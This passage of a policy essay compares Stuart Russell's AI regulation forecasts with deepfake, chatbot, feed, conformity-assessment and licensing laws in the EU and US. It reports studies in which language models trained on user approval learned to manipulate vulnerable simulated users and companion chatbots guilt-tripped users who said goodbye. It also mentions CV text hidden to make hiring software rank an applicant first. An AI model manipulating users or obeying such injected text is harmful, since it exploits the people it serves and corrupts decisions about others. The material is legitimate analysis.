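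Congress acted only on sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum prison term is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. The act also criminalizes threats to publish such an image, but not making one and keeping it.

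Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that platforms with two days to decide will delete first and check later, and that the act sets no penalty for a false request. The danger is greatest for lawful material that somebody powerful wants removed.

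Unlike the German law that Russell criticised, the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both the platform and the person who posts the material.

### What the First Amendment allows

California tried to extend removal and punishment to faked election recordings in 2024, but a federal court blocked the effort. Assembly Bill 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" audio or video about candidates, election officials or voting equipment. Assembly Bill 2655 required large platforms to block or label similar material around elections. Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies as "Mr Reagan", had published a fake Kamala Harris advertisement with an AI copy of her voice. He sued in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and later plaintiffs included the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

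Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). California had argued that such fakes resemble defamation and fraud, which the Constitution does not protect. Mendez disagreed because fraud requires someone to have relied on the lie or suffered from it, whereas AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to do damage. AB 2839 also let anyone who received the fake sue, while defamation law gives that right to the injured person.

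The statute also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that made a candidate look bad but not those that made her look good. Such a law has to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means available. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason, citing the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary and urged people not to vote. But he found that the state had not shown why milder measures would fail. It could have confined the law to lies about when and where to vote, for example, or let only the injured candidate sue.

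AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer in text so large that it would often fill the screen. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also found the statute unconstitutionally vague. A fake video of a candidate promising open borders might lose her some votes and win her others, and California's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was illegal.

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on a different ground. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state law. Courthouse News reports that Mendez relied only on Section 230, saying he did not need to decide the First Amendment question, and that his ruling covered only the platforms X and Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects. The ruling was on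 appeal in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). A federal removal rule does not face the same obstacle, because Congress can write exceptions to its own laws.

The AB 2839 injunction protects only the named plaintiffs. The statute remains law, so another parodist would have to win the same argument in court, although this order would help.

An article in the National Law Review recommends Arizona's approach instead. Arizona requires a label on deceptive deepfakes of candidates only in the 90 days before an election, fines violators $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, and exempts satire. A second law lets candidates sue over digital impersonation. Arizona's approach is narrower than AB 2839, but it may not be as safe from constitutional challenge as the article suggests. Mendez held that even a purely factual label triggers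 strict scrutiny when the state imposes it on non-commercial speech, as Arizona does.

*Kohls* largely supports Russell's remark about the constitutional limits on American law. It is also a problem for his own proposal, which, taken literally, would apply to Kohls's Harris parody. A rule that broad would treat flattering and hostile fakes alike, and so avoid the charge of favouring one side, but it would cover even more lawful speech than AB 2839 did. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron rejected a flat ban in *Deep Fakes* (2019), published the same year as Russell's book, because altering images and sound is not harmful in itself and has many good uses.

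Sexual fakes are easier to regulate than election fakes. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, reasoning that the laws protect privacy. A fake exposes nothing that was private, so a state defending its deepfake law would have to rely more on the victim's humiliation and loss of control. It could still cite an identifiable victim who did not consent, whereas AB 2839 protected voters at large.

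### The closest match to Russell's proposal

Russell proposed penalizing people for making fake recordings, so the laws can be compared by whether making one is illegal even before anyone else sees it.

| Law | Is making the fake enough? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | No. The deployer must label it by the time people first see or hear it |
| AI Act, ban on intimate fakes | Yes, but only for sexual material and not for purely personal use |
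| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No. The crime is publishing or threatening to publish |
| Texas, 2023 | Yes, for sexually explicit videos |
| New Jersey, 2025 | Yes, if the purpose is to commit or further another offence |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No. The imitator must make the voice available to the public |

The Texas and New Jersey laws, which punish the maker, are the closest to what Russell described. The EU and US states have enacted his proposal only in weaker form, since no law covered here punishes every fictitious recording of a real person.

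The laws on sexual images also follow the reasoning behind his proposal. He argued from telephone-recording laws, which apply whether or not the recording is true. The EU's ban and the Texas statute also apply regardless of truth, because they depend on whether the person depicted agreed. California's election law depended on whether viewers would be deceived, and a court then had to consider who decides what is deceptive.

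## Rules against manipulative and addictive design

Near the end of *Human Compatible*, Russell predicted rules that would go beyond labels and restrict products designed to "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior". His main example was the software that picks the next post or video on a social network. Companies set it to maximize clicks. It can do this by learning what a person likes, but Russell argued that it would also learn to change the person, because people with extreme views click more predictably.

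*The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) generalises from Russell's example, arguing that a system that learns people's preferences is often not neutral towards them. Russell was describing the algorithm's incentives, not a measured effect. He still hedged in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, writing that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. Legislators can act on that kind of suspicion, but it isn't enough for a regulator who has to prove harm.

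### The EU's bans on manipulation

The AI Act's list of prohibited practices begins with two kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) protects everybody. To show a breach, an authority has to establish all of these elements:

- Technique: the AI system uses subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Distortion: the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
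- Decision: someone therefore does something they would not otherwise have done.
- Significant harm: this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. The authority must still show distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Act's examples of social or economic situations include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, so the article probably doesn't cover a lonely adult with a steady income.

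In February 2025, two days after these bans began to apply, the European Commission approved its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. The guidelines are non-binding (Pingen, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). Their treatment of manipulative techniques is close to Russell's reasoning. Under the guidelines, a system can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, for instance because training on human feedback rewarded manipulation. Psychological and financial harm count as well as physical harm, and small harms can be added together over time.

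In their examples, the ban could cover a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicide. It could also cover a game that studies each child and times unpredictable rewards to produce compulsive play. A companion that is merely warm and humanlike, so that people enjoy using it, is lawful. So is a music service that detects its listeners' moods and picks songs to match, if it avoids playing them too many depressing ones, because listening to music does not cause significant harm.

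Most recommendation algorithms resemble the music service. An authority could perhaps show that a feed had learned a manipulative technique, but it would also have to identify a decision that the user would not otherwise have made. Watching forty more minutes of video is a weak candidate. A gradual change in someone's politics is weaker still, because it has no date and many other possible causes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Three months may be too short to detect the gradual change Russell had in mind, but an authority would need better evidence than a null result.

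No authority appears to have announced a fine under either ban. Regulators have used older laws instead. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million under the GDPR, partly because it had no effective age checks. For feeds, the stronger European law is the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their design and to offer a feed not based on profiling. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act with its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. Under the act, the Commission does not have to identify a user whom the feed seriously harmed.

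### Evidence of dependence on chatbots

The best evidence for Russell's mechanism now comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. One model urged a simulated taxi driver who was trying to quit methamphetamine to take a small dose to get through the week. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often commercial chatbots manipulate people.

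For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about four cases in ten, the chatbot answered the goodbye with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellness app, never did this, which suggests that companies can avoid it. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the tactics increased conversation after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect.

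Dependence over time is a harder question. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with others, whatever their group. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

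All three studies concern adults or simulated users, while the state laws mostly protect children. The figures on teenagers mainly measure use. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that nearly three quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion by May 2025 and over half used one regularly. The group sponsored one of the California bills, and that bill's legislative record cites these figures.

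### Companion chatbots

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots, in force since 5 November 2025. It covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that fails to comply. The law does not limit how addictive a companion can be.

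The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), in force since January 2026, is broadly similar but lets individuals sue. It covers any AI system that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, except customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and may not run it without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

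An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to Russell's forecast. It would have required reasonable steps to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people at slot machines. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. They also dropped regular outside audits, which were in a version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee considered.

#### The bill that Newsom vetoed

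On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of any of six kinds of behaviour. Four concerned self-harm, unsupervised therapy, violence or crime, and sexual exchanges. The other two concerned design. One was "excessive sycophancy", in which the chatbot puts agreeing with the child ahead of facts or safety, and the other was optimising for engagement at the expense of the other safeguards.

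Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban on minors using these products. He argued that teenagers have to learn how to use AI safely, and can't if the law keeps them away from it. Industry groups opposing the bill had made a similar case. They argued that a general-purpose chatbot might answer a question about weight loss sensibly and still unknowingly encourage a child's eating disorder. They also asked how a company should handle a seven-year-old's question about Santa Claus, since a kind answer might well put the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy.

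The phrase "not foreseeably capable" made the objection strong. A language model can produce almost any text with the right prompt, so hardly any company could promise that its chatbot was incapable of flattering a child. Russell asked that companies prove their software safe before selling it, and AB 1064 would have come close to requiring such proof, which the industry had no way to supply.

#### Adam's Law

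Newsom promised a new bill for 2026 and signed it, as SB 1119, on 10 September. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

The law requires reasonable measures to prevent 14 listed kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, replacing AB 1064's test of what a chatbot might conceivably do. The list in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) includes discouraging a child from taking breaks, claiming a special understanding of the child, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The ban on discouraging breaks would cover many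 of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The law therefore still addresses, in some form, both design concerns in the vetoed bill.

Unless a parent changes the settings, the operator must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and stop the chatbot from carrying over memories between conversations, with some leeway from age 16. An operator that does not check ages must give every user these protections, so some adults may be cut off after an hour. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but they lose SB 243's guaranteed $1,000 and must prove actual harm, which for emotional harm means serious distress.

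Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* notes that the law takes effect on 1 January, and it deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. On a plain reading, the three-hour reminders and the limits on sexual content will lapse for six months before anything replaces them. The general suicide protocol stays in force throughout. Independent audits, which were dropped from SB 243, will be required from 2029, though companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

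The same day, Newsom signed SB 867, which imposes a four-year ban on making and selling toys with chatbots for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Companies cannot comply by taking reasonable measures. This is the only American law covered here that touches on Russell's worry about lifelike machines and small children, though it regulates the toys' conversation and not their appearance.

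### Addictive feeds

In 2024, California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act restricted the kind of feed that Russell described. Both laws bar platforms from using data about minors to select the posts in their feeds, unless a parent consents. Neither requires proof that the feed harmed anyone, so they avoid the obstacle in the AI Act. New York's law will take effect early in 2027, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). California's already applies to users whom platforms know to be children, and from 1 January 2027 it will apply to everyone they have not reasonably determined to be an adult.

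NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged SB 976 under the First Amendment. A federal judge blocked the law's limits on notifications but not its restriction on feeds. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals also let the feed restriction stand, but blocked a rule that hid like counts from children by default. The court held that NetChoice could not argue for its members as a group, because whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how that company's algorithm works. The companies then sued separately, and the same court will probably hear the case in spring 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

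In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform exercises protected editorial judgment when it arranges posts according to its own standards. It expressly left open whether that protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave online. This distinction fits Russell's account of feeds designed to maximize clicks, because the more a feed is designed that way, the less it resembles editing and the weaker the company's free-speech claim becomes.

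California's AB 1709, which Newsom also signed on 10 September 2026, bans platforms from giving anyone under 16 a personalised feed or autoplay, even with parental consent. An April draft, the California Legislature's *AB 1709* (2026), defined an "addictive feature" as a psychologically exploitative one that foreseeably leads to compulsive use, which was close to Russell's wording. The enacted version instead names particular features and lets the attorney general add others, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* (2026). A list is easier to obey and enforce, but it also covers feeds that no child uses compulsively.

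Google, Meta and TikTok sued California's attorney general over AB 1709 on 4 November, and no court had ruled two days later. TikTok's complaint describes a mother who has set a 30-minute daily limit and wants her daughter to see videos by musicians and science teachers. Under AB 1709, she cannot choose that feed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that platforms will have to collect more information from every user to identify the children, Silberling reports in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*. EPIC, a privacy group, supports the law because it targets the platforms' features and lets children keep their accounts. An earlier version would have barred under-16s from having accounts on these platforms.

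| Law | Does it forbid a design? | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Yes, if significant harm results or is likely | Everyone under (a), vulnerable people under (b) |
| New York companion law | No. It requires notices and a suicide protocol | All users |
| SB 243 | Mostly no. It adds limits on sexual content to notices and a protocol | All users, with extra duties for known minors |
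| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Yes. It lists behaviour to prevent and limits time by default | Under-18s |
| SB 976 and SAFE for Kids Act | Yes, unless a parent consents | Under-18s |
| AB 1709, from January 2027 | Yes, with no parental exception | Under-16s |

Russell's forecast has come true in weaker form in the EU, where the ban is in force but sets a high bar for a violation, and for children in California, where much of the law has yet to take effect. He did not limit the forecast to children, and the algorithm he described affected adult voters. The American feed laws protect only minors. The chatbot laws give adults notices and a suicide protocol, but protect them from addictive design only when an operator does not check ages and must therefore apply the children's protections to everyone.

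## Proof of safety before sale, and licensing

A ban on autoplay leaves a company free to sell any feature that legislators have not listed. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined software templates that would put the burden on the company. A vendor could not sell a program until it showed that the program fitted a design already proved safe. Governments use at least three instruments to keep unsafe products off the market, though people often call all of them "licensing".

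| Instrument | What it controls | Who decides | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Whether a company may carry on an activity at all | An official, who can later take the licence away | Running a nuclear power station |
| Product approval | Whether one particular product may go on sale | A regulator who reviews the maker's evidence | A new medicine |
| Conformity with a template | Whether a product fits a published specification | The maker or an outside inspector | A toy with a CE mark |

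These instruments require different amounts of knowledge. An official can license a company based on its staff, money and record without knowing how to test its products. A drug regulator needs evidence about the drug itself, but clinical trials can provide it even if nobody understands why the drug works. A template works only if somebody has already written down what a safe product looks like.

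In 2019 Russell chose design templates, the instrument that requires the most knowledge, and expected the proofs to come before the rules. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) kept that order, with researchers first agreeing on templates for provably beneficial AI so that policymakers had something concrete to write into law. Russell was less hopeful about enforcement, because a malicious developer could remove the safeguards and governments have a poor record against ordinary malware.

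### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU adopted the template model without waiting for proofs. Its product law has worked this way for decades: the maker of a toy or a lift checks it against common requirements and attaches the CE mark. The AI Act applies the same method to high-risk systems, and Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and tests the system against thresholds set beforehand. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and repeat the exercise throughout the system's life.
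- Data (Article 10): training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must look for biases.
- Records (Articles 11 and 12): the provider writes technical documentation before sale, and the system logs events automatically.
- Instructions (Article 13): deployers must learn how accurate the system is and where it fails.
- Human oversight (Article 14): the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.
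- Performance (Article 15): the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Under Article 43, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself in seven of the eight listed fields, including hiring, credit and policing. Biometric systems need an outside inspector unless the provider has followed official technical standards in full. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through the checks that product law already requires, usually with an outside inspector. The Act's preamble attributes the reliance on self-assessment to certifiers' limited experience. The Commission can later extend outside checks to the seven self-assessed fields.

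The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on where people use it, not whether it is powerful enough to escape their control. Of the seven articles, only Article 14 comes close to the problem *Human Compatible* is about, and it assumes the machine will stop when someone presses the button. Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, but they don't require approval before release either.

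### A hiring tool from design to sale

Suppose a company in Ghent builds software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for nursing jobs. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A program that only converted CVs into a standard format might be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, but the ranking software can't be exempt because it profiles people.

The company starts by writing down what could go wrong. The software might mark down women who took time off to raise children, or nurses who trained abroad. For each risk, the company picks a measure, such as the gap in ranking between equally experienced men and women, and sets its own limit, since the Act does not specify one.

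The company then examines its data, probably past hiring decisions by the hospitals that are its customers. If those hospitals preferred local graduates, the software will learn to prefer them too. Testing for ethnic bias requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Digital Omnibus made this easier by widening the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

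The company then needs documentation, logs and a screen on which a recruiter can see and overrule the ranking. Under Article 15 it should also expect applicants to cheat, for instance by hiding white text in a CV that instructs the software to rank them first. A feature that inferred nervousness from a video interview would fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission's guidelines extend to recruitment.

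For the conformity assessment, the company's own staff confirm that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, that the technical documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that the design process matches the documentation. The company then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it without any review by an official. Market surveillance authorities can later demand the documentation and order a bad product off the market. The company must do a new assessment if it substantially modifies the tool.

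The hospital, as deployer, has to put a competent person in charge of the tool, tell applicants that it is using the tool, and keep the logs for at least six months. A rejected applicant can ask what part the software played and the main reasons for the decision, which is more than Russell expected people to get from the GDPR.

The provider's duties start on 2 December 2027. Under the Act's transitional rule, a tool that goes on sale before then can stay on sale without any assessment until the provider significantly changes the design. European discrimination and data protection laws still apply to it.

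### The late standards and the postponement

Technical standards were supposed to make words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" measurable. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, which makes these standards the closest thing in EU law to Russell's templates. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

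In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline that would apply even if they were not. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates that delayed the rules by sixteen months for the listed fields and twelve months for products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment was signed on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date for the listed fields.

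Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules will start whether or not the standards exist. Guidance was late too. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July. FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, listed the guidelines on three articles about overlaps between the Act and other EU law as yet to come.

The EU has enacted conformity assessment but postponed it, and even when fully in force it will be a weaker form of what Russell described. Standards specify what a provider should measure and record, whereas Russell's templates would have come with a proof that anything built to them was safe.

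### Proposals to license developers

Neither book proposed requiring a licence to build AI, but several people did within a few months in 2023. On 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Russell testified to the same subcommittee in July.

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, argued that providers must show that a product meets safety criteria before selling it, as the rules on aviation, medicines and sandwiches already require. He added, "If that's not possible, so be it." He admitted that nobody could write such criteria for AI. Nobody knew how to define the systems that threaten human existence without also banning harmless ones, and nobody understood the technology well enough to mandate a template, as governments do with standard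 nuclear reactor designs.

So he asked for measures a state could take with less knowledge. Besides enforcing the bans on conduct and the kill switch requirement from his opening statement, it could license providers and register hardware, software systems and perhaps large training runs. He wanted a new agency with power to make rules, because Congress could not pass bills as fast as the technology changed. He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient, since a system might satisfy them all and still do harm.

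Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework that September. The framework proposed that an independent body license and audit companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The licensing scheme never became a bill. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The model would not have to pass the tests to go on sale. Congress has not enacted the bill.

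Altman changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In California, SB 1047 at first included a state regulator for the most powerful models, but legislators removed the regulator from the bill before the final vote.

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked in April 2023 for mandatory outside audits and certification, national AI agencies and controls on access to computing power. Anthony Aguirre, another of its founders, went further in his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, whose chapter *Engineering the future* calls for keeping uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence closed off while building many other kinds of AI. In October 2025 the institute organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Russell explained in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (Handelsblatt, 2026) that, under its terms,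 such systems may exist only once there is a way to make them safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. That prohibition is conditional, at least on paper, whereas the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would impose a permanent ban.

Licensing returned to Congress in July 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have a Commerce Department official license the organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The models themselves would need no permission, but once development had started, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An earlier draft would have made the largest developers hire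 licensed auditors every six months, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quotes Obernolte as hoping for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

A Senate draft would come closer to product approval. Negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and federal authority to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

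The executive branch has already suspended a model without a licensing statute. Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and lifted the restriction a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had begun talks with the main laboratories about a regime like the one for medicines. This is second-hand, and no public proposal confirms it. Russell was still asking for licences in June, in a Guardian column that AInauten's *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?* (2026) summarises.

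No legislature in the EU or the United States has adopted a licence to build or release AI models.

### Is licensing workable?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answered Altman within a month in a post called *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that a regulator would have to police a growing number of developers, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year and anyone can copy a model once its files are public. They also expected licensing to do harm by limiting development to a few companies, since thousands of products would then use the same few models and one attack would work against all of them. They preferred to strengthen attackers' targets, such as email systems and social networks.

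In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, describe the problems a licensing agency would face. Officials who grant licences need a standard to judge applicants by, but most of the harms people fear from AI have no accepted measurement. Without one, officials have to rely on their own discretion, which large companies with lawyers and former officials on staff are best able to influence. The government would also have to compete with those companies to hire people who understand the models.

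Supporters of licensing can answer the point about cost by proposing to license only the most advanced models. Old abilities get cheaper, but the newest models keep getting more expensive to train, and few companies can afford them. A threshold set in computing power therefore covers few developers at any one time. A smaller company could still reach the same ability below the threshold some years later, so this kind of licence delays the spread of a dangerous capability but cannot prevent it.

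Russell's more radical proposal was to build the check into the chip. The handful of manufacturers able to make advanced processors could design them to run only software that carries a signature from an authorised producer or, better, a proof of its own safety that the hardware can check. Computer scientists have known how to attach proofs to small programs since the 1990s. He liked the idea partly because it would remove the need for "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities", which suggests that he regarded licences as a stopgap. He conceded that the switch would take a huge effort, and it would not affect chips already in use.

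Russell answered the charge that licences protect incumbents by pointing out that American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. This shows that permits need not close a market, but it does not answer Guha and colleagues' objection, because health inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like and, by Russell's own account, nobody can yet say the equivalent for AI. Drafters can limit the damage to competition more directly by exempting small companies, and the FRONTIER Act scales its duties to a company's revenue and resources. Altman's reversal is also evidence against the suspicion that large companies want licences to shut out rivals, though a company may oppose a strict licence and still profit from a mild one.

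### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

The objections would be much weaker if developers could prove safety in the way Russell hoped. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he and Tegmark wrote with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, defines a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

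For the tool that ranks nurses, the specification might cap the difference in ranking between equally qualified men and women. The world model would have to describe the people who apply and define "equally qualified", and a proof would hold only as far as that description matched real applicants. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody has a model of people, cells or economies accurate enough for a proof to guarantee what happens in the physical world. Dalrymple and his co-authors partly anticipated this objection, arguing that the model need not be complete so long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution. Such a model is plausible for a power grid, but much less so for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything.

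Verification works at small scale. Engineers routinely prove chip designs correct before manufacture. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of neural networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions, such as that a network would give no warning when the other aircraft was far enough away. Each network had about 13,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ChatGPT had 175 billion in 2023, according to Russell's testimony, and no one has specified what it should never do in a form that a verifier could use. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a programme, designed by Dalrymple, to build tools for such guarantees.

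Russell lists several theorems that support his own design, in which the machine is uncertain about what people want. According to one, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off. The theorems hold for idealised games under stated assumptions. In a footnote to his testimony, Russell wrote that the technology was far from developed enough to serve as a required template.

Russell's condition, a precise meaning for safety and a method of achieving it, is still unmet. He told Handelsblatt in January 2026 that safety is hard to define for AI, though fairly simple for an aeroplane. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that the next month he called training language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe". He compared the limit for European nuclear plants, a failure risk below one in ten million a year,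 with the 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction that some AI companies have acknowledged. Nuclear engineers calculate their figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while the AI figures are people's opinions. Nobody knows how to measure the AI risk, so a regulator could not hold a developer to a similar limit.

Russell now draws a different conclusion from the missing proof. In 2019 he concluded that he had nothing to recommend to governments. By 2024, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he had moved from a template to product approval, with airworthiness certificates and clinical trials as the model. In September 2026, interviewed for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he asked for "a barrier across the track" that a company may pass only once it has demonstrated safety. If a legislature took that literally and required a proof,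 it would keep every large language model off the market, because no developer could supply one. The template scheme was never adopted, but that does not make it a failed forecast, because Russell expected it only after the proofs had arrived.

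## California's SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have put duties on developers of powerful AI models without requiring licences. Russell publicly urged the state to adopt it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the full text in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

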